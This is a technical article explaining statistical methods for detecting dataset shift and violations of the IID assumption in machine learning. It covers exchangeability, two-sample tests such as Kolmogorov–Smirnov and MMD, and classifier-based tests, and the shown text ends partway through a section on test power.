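# Detecting dataset shift and violations of the IID assumption in machine learning

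## What do IID, exchangeable and dataset shift mean?

Machine learning fits a model to past examples to predict new ones. Nearly all of its standard methods assume that the observations are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that they all come from the same probability distribution and don't depend on each other. The assumption covers the training examples, the held-out examples used to measure accuracy, and the new cases the model will be used on. It often fails. For example, when a hospital replaces its scanner or a shop gains customers in a new country, the new data no longer have the same distribution as the training data. This difference is called dataset shift. Statisticians have developed tests for dataset shift and for other violations of the IID assumption, such as dependence between observations that are close together in time.

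Vovk recounts in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) that Jacob Bernoulli used the IID assumption to state his law of large numbers, and that Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not remain constant.

### IID and exchangeable sequences

Write $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ for the observations. In supervised learning each one is a pair $(X, Y)$ of an input and its label, for instance an image and the name of what it shows. The sequence is IID if there is a single distribution $Q$ such that

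$$P(Z_1 \in A_1, \ldots, Z_n \in A_n) = Q(A_1) \cdots Q(A_n)$$

for all events $A_1, \ldots, A_n$. The order of the factors on the right makes no difference to the product, which leads to a weaker property. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same when its elements change places: $(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every permutation $\sigma$. Every IID sequence is exchangeable. The reverse fails, and since exchangeable observations still share one distribution when taken singly, what they can lack is independence.

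If we draw all five balls at random, without replacement, from an urn with three red balls and two black ones, each of the ten possible colour orders has probability 1/10, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second ball has a 3/5 probability of being red overall, but a 1/2 probability if the first is red.

*Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives a second example, in which the sequence can continue indefinitely, unlike draws from an urn that runs empty. Someone picks a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, each with probability one half, and uses it for every toss. Two heads and a tail have probability 0.105 in any order. But the tosses aren't independent. The first lands heads with probability 0.5, and after a head the second does so with probability 0.58, because a head makes it more likely that the coin is the 0.7 one.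 In the long run, the proportion of heads approaches either 30% or 70%, rather than the 50% expected from a fair coin.

Every infinite exchangeable sequence works like the coin example. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every such sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, meaning that it behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution $Q$ at random and then drawn every observation independently from $Q$. (The theorem needs a mild condition on the space of possible observations, which holds in practice.) Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows that any valid test of the IID assumption is therefore also a valid test of exchangeability, so no test can distinguish the two. If a test rejects with probability at most 5% under every IID distribution, its rejection probability under a mixture is a weighted average of those probabilities,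 so it is also at most 5%. Someone who watches one endless run of the 0.7 coin, for example, sees ordinary independent tosses and cannot learn that the drawer held another coin.

De Finetti's theorem can fail for a sequence of fixed finite length. The smallest counterexample, which *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) takes from Persi Diaconis, amounts to drawing both balls from an urn with one red and one black. The two draws never match. If they were a mixture of IID draws with a random chance $p$ of red, the average of $p^2$ would have to be zero because two reds never occur, and likewise the average of $(1-p)^2$ for two blacks. Then $p$ would always have to be both 0 and 1, which is impossible. This problem doesn't arise for infinite sequences, because draws that use up a finite urn can't continue forever.

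The size of the gap depends on how many different values an observation can take. Vovk considers the numbers 1 to $N$ in random order. This sequence is exchangeable, but the probability that $N$ IID draws hit each number exactly once is at most $N!/N^N$. This bound is 0.6% at $N = 7$ and shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The gap is smaller when there are only two possible values. Exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses has a probability of at most about 2.5% under any IID distribution, while a shuffled deck of 500 "heads" cards and 500 "tails" cards always produces it.

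A short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence, however, is close to a mixture of IID sequences. Diaconis and David Freedman showed that for the first $k$ observations out of $n$, some mixture of IID sequences gives every event a probability within $k(k-1)/(2n)$ of the correct one. For the first 10 observations out of 10,000, the error is less than half a percentage point.

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain* that shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable, whatever it was before, but does not make it IID. If a publisher shuffles a dataset before releasing it, any evidence of drift in its original order is lost.

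### Dataset shift and its kinds

Let $P^{(1)}$ be the distribution of the reference data, usually the training data, and $P^{(2)}$ that of the data now being collected. Dataset shift means that $P^{(1)}(X, Y) \neq P^{(2)}(X, Y)$. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the usual names for the kinds of shift refer to the factor that moves.

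- Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ with $P(Y \mid X)$ fixed. A clinic builds a model of heart-disease risk on patients in their thirties and forties and then begins to treat pensioners. The risk at a given age and blood pressure is what it was, but the ages are new.
- Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ with $P(X \mid Y)$ fixed. In winter more of the patients have influenza, while influenza looks the same in each of them.
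- Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ itself. A medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, and the same reading now has a different label.

A change in one distribution can also change others, so the named types of shift are not cleanly separated. Suppose that 90% of influenza patients and 20% of all other patients have a fever. When influenza accounts for 5% of patients, 23.5% of patients have a fever, and a patient with a fever has influenza with probability 19%. When influenza accounts for 30% of patients, those figures rise to 41% and 66%. Only the label frequencies changed directly, but $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ changed as a result. A detector that uses only the inputs would detect this shift but could not identify its type. It would miss the new definition of hypertension, because the blood pressure readings have not changed.

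How to correct for a shift depends on its kind. In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) point out that an analyst can correct for covariate shift by reweighting the training examples so that they resemble the new inputs, and for label shift by reweighting them or by using Bayes' theorem to recalibrate the predicted probabilities. They therefore test for changes in $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ separately, as well as in the joint distribution.

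### Two designs, in batch or online

All detection methods use one of two designs. The first is a two-sample test, which checks whether a reference sample and a new sample come from the same distribution. The analyst must choose the boundary between the samples beforehand (last year against this month, say), and the test normally assumes that the observations within each sample are IID. The second design tests whether the order of a single sequence carries any information, which it does not if the sequence is exchangeable. This design can detect slow drift or dependence between neighbouring observations even when there is no clear point at which to split the data.

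The designs are closely related. If two samples come from the same distribution and all observations are independent, the pooled data are exchangeable, so the labels "reference" and "new" behave as if they were assigned at random.

Neither design can detect every violation. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a coin sequence whose first toss has one bias and all later tosses another. The sequence is not exchangeable, but the only evidence of this is a single toss, however much more data is collected. The designer of a test therefore has to choose which class of violations it should detect.

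Either design can run in batch or online. A batch test runs once, on a finished dataset of known size. An online test updates after every observation, and its user may stop at any time. An online sequence has no fixed length. If exchangeability must hold however long the sequence grows, de Finetti's theorem applies and the distinction between exchangeable and IID almost disappears, though it remains in the batch setting.

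### P-values, power and e-values

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. Here, the null hypothesis is that both samples have the same distribution or that the sequence is exchangeable. A huge family of distributions satisfies each hypothesis, and a guarantee about false alarms has to hold for all of them.

A p-value is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the data. Under the null, the probability that it is at most $\alpha$ is itself at most $\alpha$, for every $\alpha$ in that range. Rejecting the null whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null when the null is false. A detector that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but also has no power, so each figure means little without the other. Power depends on the type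 and size of the change and on the amount of data. For example, a test can be good at detecting a jump in the average but miss a change in spread.

An e-value measures evidence in another way. It is the value of a nonnegative statistic $E$ whose expectation is at most 1 under the null, and large values count against the null. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain it as a bet: a sceptic pays one dollar and receives $E$ dollars once the data are in. If the null is true, the sceptic cannot expect to gain. A large payout is then hard to reconcile with the null, and Markov's inequality makes this exact:

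$$P(E \geq 1/\alpha) \leq \alpha.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 20, because if $E$ reached 20 with probability above 5%, those cases alone would make its average greater than $20 \times 0.05 = 1$.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the sceptic suspects it lands heads 70% of the time. The sceptic starts with 1 and multiplies by $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ for every head and by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ for every tail. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the product is an e-value after any number of tosses.

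Ramdas and Wang use a small dataset to show how e-values and p-values differ. A scientist inherits a record of eight tosses, seven heads and one tail (the third toss), but doesn't know how the experiment was planned. If the plan was to toss eight times, the usual p-value is 0.035. If the plan was to continue until five heads came in a row, which also happened at the eighth toss, it is 0.078, so the same tosses are significant at 5% only under the first plan. The product above is about 6.3 under either plan. That is below the 20 needed to reject at 5%, so the e-value does not lead to a rejection here, although the first p-value would. But the e-value is valid whatever rule ended the experiment, provided the record is complete from the start and the bets did not depend on tosses still to come. Online tests need this property and get it from martingales, which model a player's capital in a fair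 game.

### The permutation principle

A p-value needs a distribution for the test statistic under the null, and with images or patient records nobody knows that distribution. The permutation principle gets round the difficulty. If order does not matter under the null, the data can supply their own comparison:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that tends to be large when the null is false, and compute it on the data as they are.
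2. Shuffle the data at random $B$ times and recompute $T$ on every reshuffled copy.
3. Report
$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{copies with } T \text{ at least as large as the original}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Under the null, the original is one more random ordering, so its value of $T$ is equally likely to take any rank among the $B + 1$ values. The chance that it lands in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, and ties can only make $p$ larger. The 1 in the numerator counts the original, so $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(B + 1)$, which is 0.05 with 19 reshuffled copies and 0.001 with 999.

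In a two-sample test, the analyst shuffles the labels "reference" and "new". Suppose the reference values are 2, 3 and 4, the new values are 7, 8 and 9, and the statistic is the new mean minus the reference mean. Of the 20 ways to divide the six numbers into two labelled groups of three, only the actual one gives a difference as large as 5, so $p = 1/20$ when all 20 are compared. For a single sequence, the analyst shuffles the time order instead, and the statistic might be the correlation between neighbouring observations.

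*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that a permutation test's false-alarm guarantee holds for any statistic $T$, as long as the data are exchangeable under the null. The test's power, however, depends on the statistic. If $T$ is the overall average of the sequence, reordering the elements doesn't change it, so every permuted copy ties with the original and $p$ is always 1. A permutation test can reject exchangeability, but it can't detect that an exchangeable sequence is not IID. For example, it can't detect the dependence among the 1,000 tosses with exactly 500 heads, because they have 500 heads in any order.

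### What a test score and a coverage guarantee assume

A model's test score is an average over held-out examples. If those examples and the future cases are IID from one distribution, then by the law of large numbers the score approximates the error users will see, given enough examples. If the distribution changes, the score is still an accurate estimate for the old distribution. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, with a mean absolute error of about 0.45 on held-out white wines. The same models did clearly worse on red wines. Not every shift does such harm, but this drop could not have been predicted from the white-wine error alone.

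Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of plausible labels in place of a single guess, depends on exchangeability in a more visible way. In its simplest form it takes a trained model and $n$ further examples with known labels, and gives each a score such as the size of the prediction error. For a new input it tries out every possible label $y$, computes the score that the input would have with that label, and forms

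$$p^y = \frac{1 + \#\{i \leq n : S_i \geq S^y_{n+1}\}}{n + 1}.$$

The prediction set contains every label with $p^y$ above $\alpha$. The formula for $p^y$ is the same as for the permutation p-value, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, interpret it as a test of whether the new example, with label $y$ attached, is exchangeable with the old ones. With 99 old examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the set misses the true label only if that label's score is among the five largest of 100. Under exchangeability this happens at most 5% of the time, however poor the model is. After a shift, new examples may have scores among the five largest more often, and the set can then miss the true label far more than 5% of the time.

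## How can two samples be tested for a difference in distribution?

A two-sample test computes one number that measures how far apart the samples are, and rejects the hypothesis that they come from the same distribution if chance alone would rarely make that number so large. The simplest tests handle a single feature, such as a patient's age. Many methods for images and text reduce each image or text to a few numbers and then use these simple tests.

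### One feature: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a sample, let $\hat F(z)$ be the share of observations that are at most $z$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

$$D = \max_z \left|\hat F_{\text{ref}}(z) - \hat F_{\text{new}}(z)\right|.$$

If 60% of last year's patients but only 45% of this year's are 50 or younger, the gap at 50 is 0.15, and $D$ is at least that large. $D$ depends only on how the two samples interleave when the analyst sorts all the values together. For a continuous feature, its distribution under the null is therefore the same whether the feature is age, income or blood pressure, and the test needs no reshuffling. With large samples of sizes $n$ and $m$, it rejects at the 5% level when

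$$D > 1.36\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}.$$

For two samples of 100 the threshold is about 0.19, and for two samples of 10,000 it is about 0.019. If the feature is height, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the average has to move by about 3.4 cm to create a true gap of 0.19, but only about 3.4 mm to create a gap of 0.019. Few models would perform noticeably worse after a 3.4 mm change. With large samples, a small p-value shows only that some difference exists, so the analyst should also look at the size of $D$.

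The KS test is better at detecting a change in the average than a change in spread. If the standard deviation of height doubled to 14 cm and the average stayed the same, the true gap would be only 0.16. A test with 100 people in each sample would often miss the change.

### Many features: the Bonferroni correction

Most datasets have more than one feature. If an analyst tests 20 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. With the Bonferroni correction, the analyst divides the level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $K$ and reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. The chance of any false alarm is then at most $K \times \alpha/K = \alpha$, regardless of how the features depend on each other.

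The correction for multiple tests changes the KS threshold by a much smaller factor than it changes the significance level. For 784 features, the level for each test falls from 0.05 to 0.00006, but the KS threshold for two samples of 100 rises only from 0.19 to about 0.32.

A more serious weakness is that one-feature tests cannot detect a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose a database error shuffles the weight column, so that each person's height is now paired with someone else's weight. Both columns contain the same values as before, so $D$ is zero for each.

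Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, encountered this problem in artificial data streams where $P(X)$ stays fixed and $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. They tested inputs and labels together as one vector. KS tests with the Bonferroni correction missed every stream in two of the five families, while tests that combine the features detected all of them. They caution that those tests may have responded partly to a change in the label frequencies, which they did not test separately from the change in $P(Y \mid X)$.

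### All features together: the maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues developed, compares all features jointly. It starts from a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two observations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2\right),$$

which equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. If $U$ and $U'$ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and $V$ and $V'$ from the new one, then

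$$\text{MMD}^2 = E\,k(U, U') + E\,k(V, V') - 2E\,k(U, V).$$

In words, this is the sum of the average similarities within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are equal, the terms cancel. The name comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, taken over all functions in a certain class. For kernels called characteristic, such as the Gaussian, this class is rich enough that the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal.

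To estimate it from samples $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ and $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, one replaces each expectation by an average over pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(u_i, u_j) + \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(v_i, v_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(u_i, v_j).$$

In the earlier example, the reference values are 2, 3 and 4 and the new values are 7, 8 and 9. With $\gamma = 4$, the average similarity is 0.886 within each sample and 0.244 between them, so the estimate is about 1.28.

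Unlike the KS test, the MMD test has no single threshold that suits all data, so analysts usually get one by shuffling the labels, as in the permutation test described earlier. In the example, the actual split gives the largest MMD of all 20 splits. Swapping the two labels gives the same value, so $p = 2/20$. The difference in means gave 1/20 because swapping the labels reverses its sign.

Shuffling does not change the similarities, so the computer needs to calculate them only once. Even so, their number grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 form about 2 million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 form 200 million.

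The bandwidth $\gamma$ affects the power of the test. If it is too small, almost no two observations count as similar, and if it is too large, nearly all of them do. The 4 in the example came from a common rule, the median heuristic, which sets $\gamma$ to the median distance between all pairs of observations. In simulations for *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues found that this rule gave the highest power for normal distributions with different means, while larger bandwidths did better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails. An analyst can also avoid relying on a single bandwidth by combining several kernels in one statistic, as *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) proposes.

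### Why power falls in high dimension

With a characteristic kernel, the power of the MMD test approaches 1 for any fixed difference as the samples grow, but this result doesn't give the sample size needed. Reddi and colleagues showed that the MMD can shrink towards zero as features are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. Some researchers had inferred that the test works well in high dimension because the error in estimating the MMD shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ whatever the number of features $d$, but that rate doesn't account for the change in the MMD.

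Simulations had disagreed about whether power falls as the number of features $d$ grows because they changed the problem's difficulty in different ways. Suppose two normal distributions have the same variance in every direction, and one has its mean at the origin. If the other has its mean at $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, each added feature provides more evidence of a difference, and earlier simulations of this kind found that power hardly fell. If its mean is at $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$, the added features contribute only noise.

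Reddi and colleagues argue that the second comparison is the fair one. It keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant, a standard measure of how hard it is to tell two distributions apart. For normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the median heuristic gives a bandwidth of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and then

$$\text{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{e\,\sigma^2 (d+2)}.$$

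Increasing the number of features from 10 to 1,000 reduces this by a factor of more than 80, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays the same. With a bandwidth much smaller than the median, the MMD shrinks exponentially with dimension. In their simulations, power fell as dimension increased at every bandwidth they tried. They describe the work as a first step because they did not prove a general result about power.

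### Reducing the data before testing

Even small images have many features. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image has 784, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072. Texts differ in length, so they do not have a fixed list of features to compare. The usual solution is to convert each image or text into a short vector and run the two-sample test on those vectors.

Converting the data does not raise the false-alarm rate if the analyst fixes the conversion beforehand, because when two distributions are equal, any fixed function of the data also has the same distribution under both. However, the analyst should not use the model's own training examples as the reference sample. A network can behave differently on examples it was trained on, which could cause the test to indicate a shift when there is none.

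If the deployed model is a classifier, it already provides such a conversion. For each input, it outputs a probability for every class, often called the softmax output. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced black-box shift detection, which compares these outputs on old and new data. The test requires no labels for the new data and no access to the model's internals.

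Lipton and colleagues designed this method for label shift, where it has a theoretical justification. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of influenza patients and 10% of all others. Under label shift, these two rates stay the same. If influenza accounts for 5% of patients, the classifier flags 13.5% of all patients, and if it accounts for 30%, the classifier flags 31%. The predictions therefore reflect the change in label frequencies even though the classifier makes many mistakes. They would not reflect it if the classifier flagged 40% of both groups. In general, the method requires an invertible confusion matrix, the table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. Lipton and colleagues show that if this condition holds, the method works even when the classifier is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated.

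### The "Failing Loudly" comparison

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether this idea also works for other kinds of shift, and compared it with other ways of reducing images. They used two collections of small images with ten classes each: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They left a held-out validation set unchanged and altered the test set in several ways:

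- They added random noise at three strengths.
- They rotated, moved and enlarged images, also at three strengths.
- They made adversarial changes, which are small changes to the pixels that cause a classifier to make mistakes.
- They removed some or all of the images of one class, which they called a knock-out.
- They combined changes to the images with a knock-out, or kept only one class and altered its images.

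In most cases the change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Every experiment was repeated on five random splits of the data, with tests at the 5% significance level on between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set. The MMD test was run on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

The reductions included principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most, and random projections. They also included two autoencoders, networks that compress an image so that a second network can reconstruct it. One autoencoder was trained, and the other had random weights. All four methods produced 32 numbers per image. The comparison also covered a classifier's probabilities, its predicted classes alone, and a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell old data from new. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that each combination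 detected.

| Reduction | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pixels) | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | KS | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Random projection | KS | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Trained autoencoder | KS | 18% | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifier probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
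| Predicted classes | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| None (raw pixels) | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier probabilities | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

Applying KS tests to a classifier's predicted probabilities detected shift best overall, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. Using only the predicted class worked much worse, because a shift can lower a classifier's confidence before changing any of its predictions.

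Rabanser and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that many one-feature tests together detected shifts about as often as one joint test. With 1,000 images and raw pixels as features, KS tests detected 54% of shifts and the MMD detected 55%, even though the KS tests had to be corrected for hundreds or thousands of comparisons. This result depends on the shifts they chose. Noise and rotation change the distribution of individual pixels, which one-feature tests can detect. None of the simulated shifts resembled the scrambled weight column.

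Detection rates also varied widely between shifts. With 100 images, KS tests on classifier probabilities detected 63% of the cases with strong noise but only 3% of those with weak noise, and using 10,000 images raised the rate for weak noise only to 10%. With 1,000 images, the tests detected 84% of shifts that affected every image, compared with 54% of those that affected one in ten.

Knock-outs are pure label shifts, yet they were among the hardest shifts to detect. The same tests detected 7% of them with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The KS threshold explains these figures well. If the classifier is nearly always confident and correct, $D$ for the reduced class is roughly the drop in that class's share. Removing all, half or a tenth of the images in one of ten classes lowers its share from 10% to 0%, 5.3% or 9.1%, so $D$ is about 0.10, 0.05 or 0.01. With ten tests, the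 threshold is about 0.24 for two samples of 100, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.024 for 10,000, so the test should detect none, one and two of the three knock-outs respectively.

Finally, they tested the original division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had generally treated as random, and found a significant difference. Many of the images that stood out were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A direct KS comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the Bonferroni threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. So the original split is not IID, but the difference is hard to see and did not harm the classifier.

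Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average for KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and the MMD. They did not repeat the tests on classifier probabilities, so their work does not confirm the main finding.

### What a reduction can discard

A reduction maps many different images to the same short vector, so a shift can change the images without changing the distribution of the vectors. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that such cases are easy to construct, but thought them unlikely unless someone set out to deceive the detector.

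Later results show that tests on a classifier's outputs can miss ordinary image changes. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) applied Gaussian blur to half of the images in MNIST samples of 100. Even at the strongest of six blur levels, KS tests on classifier probabilities detected the change only 5% of the time. The classifier is trained to identify digits, so its output need not retain information about sharpness.

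Their alternative, MAGDiff, uses an earlier stage of the same network. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of the network. For each image, multiply every input to the layer by the weights of its outgoing connections. This gives a matrix that describes how the layer responds to the image.
2. Average these matrices over training images of each class.
3. For a new image, compute the distance from its matrix to each class average. With ten classes, this gives ten numbers.
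4. Compare the old and new values of each number with a KS test, and apply the Bonferroni correction.

This test had a power of 92% on the blurred images. With samples of 100, its power averaged 41% across all datasets, types of shift and shift strengths, compared with 25% for classifier probabilities. With samples of 1,000, the averages were 80% and 59%. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

MAGDiff did not always do better than classifier probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, it did slightly worse with the last layer (45% against 46%) and better with the third from last (54%). It brought no improvement for label shift, where the classifier's output already contains the relevant information. Arnal and colleagues also tried testing MAGDiff and classifier probabilities together, but the results were unimpressive, which they attribute to the stricter Bonferroni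 correction.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have moved from artificial changes to datasets that differ naturally. One such dataset is CIFAR-10.1, a set of photographs that researchers collected separately to match CIFAR-10. Classifiers that do well on CIFAR-10 do worse on CIFAR-10.1. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) reduces each image to four numbers with a network trained to place images of the same class close together, and reports a clear shift between the two sets. It reports a relatively small difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5m, a set of images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10.

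Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested downloadable software. They further trained networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to classify aerial images. Switching to aerial images from other collections lowered one network's accuracy from 98% to 84%. They ran the tests on the numbers that the network computes just before its final classification.

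The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves instead of taking the largest gap, consistently detected the shift with only 16 images at a time. Other methods needed more images, and the ranking of methods changed with the network and the dataset. Almansour and Tonguz define the detection rate as the share of shifted groups of images that a method flags. A method that flags everything would score 100%, so the detection rate alone does not establish which method is best.

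Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, can also produce the vectors, but there is still little evidence for this approach. *TabMF* (2026) uses them to represent whole tables of data as vectors. Across nine prediction tasks, the distance between the vectors for the old and new data had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the loss of accuracy. But this distance is not a test, because it comes with no threshold or false-alarm rate. Nine tasks are also too few to rank the models that produced the vectors.

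### Choosing the reference sample

All these tests rely on the reference sample being representative of normal conditions and on the observations within each sample being independent. If the reference sample is unrepresentative, a correct test will report a difference unrelated to the shift the analyst is looking for.

Pullu and colleagues saw this in a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They split the table in order into 50 blocks, added an artificial label, and changed how the label depended on the inputs in some of the later blocks. They compared each block with a fixed reference. The KS tests rejected for every block, whether or not the label had changed, and the MMD test rejected for 98% of the unchanged blocks.

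They trace the KS failure to two columns of identification numbers. They ran the KS tests on the first 10,000 rows of a reference table and the first 20,000 rows of each block, not on random samples, and the identification numbers in these rows showed a gap of about 0.20 in every block. The change in the label produced a gap of only 0.06. The threshold at these sample sizes is about 0.02, so the distributions probably did differ, as the tests indicated. They have not yet tried random sampling or removing the two columns to solve the problem.

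A faster approximation of the MMD, whose computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, gave more useful results. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold from the values that the statistic took in 29 blocks before the change, rather than by permutation. This allows for ordinary variation between blocks, which a test of exact equality treats as a shift. When the change flipped 5% to 10% of all labels, the method flagged 80% of the changed blocks and 3% of the unchanged ones. The 3% may be too low, because it includes the blocks used to set the threshold. The method detected nothing when the change flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

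## How can a classifier be used to detect shift?

The tests described so far measure the difference between two samples in a way the analyst fixes in advance, for example by choosing a kernel. A classifier can instead learn from the data how the samples differ. The analyst trains it to distinguish reference observations from new ones, then measures its accuracy on held-out observations. If both samples come from the same distribution, its accuracy should be no better than chance.

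*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea of using classification errors to measure a difference back to the 1950s. Jerome Friedman turned it into a two-sample test in 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied the classifier two-sample test, the version now in common use.

### The test step by step

1. Take equal numbers of reference and new observations. Label the reference ones 0 and the new ones 1.
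2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that an observation is new.
4. Predict 1 for each held-out observation whose probability is above 1/2, and 0 for the others. The test statistic is the accuracy, the share of correct predictions.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance.

If there is no shift, each prediction on the $n_{\text{te}}$ held-out observations is right with probability 1/2, so the number of correct predictions behaves like the number of heads in $n_{\text{te}}$ fair coin tosses. The accuracy is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}})$.

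Suppose a classifier gets 114 of 200 held-out observations right, an accuracy of 57%. Under chance guessing, the standard deviation of the accuracy is about 3.54 percentage points, so the result is $z = 7/3.54 \approx 1.98$ standard deviations above chance. The one-sided p-value is about 0.024 (the exact binomial probability is 0.028), so the test rejects the hypothesis of no shift at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because an accuracy below 50% is not a sign of shift.

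*Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing the classifier's accuracy with a p-value, and notes that the accuracy is typically close to 50%. If a classifier gets 51% of 100,000 held-out observations right, the difference it has found is tiny, but its accuracy is more than six standard deviations above chance.

### Permutation thresholds and AUC

The normal approximation can be poor when the held-out set is small. It also fails under cross-validation, because every observation is also used for training and the predictions are no longer independent. Setting the threshold by permutation avoids the approximation. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this. The faster one keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels. The slower one shuffles all the labels and retrains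 the classifier for every shuffle, which may give more power. Both control the false-alarm rate at any sample size.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret when the samples are unbalanced. A deployed model's monitoring data often includes far more reference data than new data. If 90% of the observations are reference data, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is 90% accurate. Kim and colleagues therefore average the accuracies on the two samples, which brings chance accuracy back to 50%.

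This doesn't help if the classifier rarely predicts "new". Suppose heights are normally distributed, the new people are one standard deviation taller on average, and there are nine reference people for each new one. A well-calibrated classifier labels someone as new only if they are at least 2.7 standard deviations taller than the reference average. It labels 4.5% of the new people and 0.35% of the reference people as new, so its accuracy averaged over the two groups is only 52%.

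The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is a better statistic here. It is the probability that a randomly chosen new observation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen reference observation, so it is 50% under the null and doesn't depend on a cut-off. In the height example it is 76%. The analyst could also give the two samples equal weight in training, which would raise the average accuracy to 69%.

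The AUC is a rescaled Mann–Whitney statistic, one of the statistics Friedman suggested for comparing the two samples' scores. He trained the classifier on all the observations and then scored those same observations, which exaggerates the difference between the samples. His test therefore needs a threshold computed by permuting the sample labels and retraining the classifier for each permutation.

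### What determines the power

No classifier can have an accuracy above

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P^{(1)}, P^{(2)}),$$

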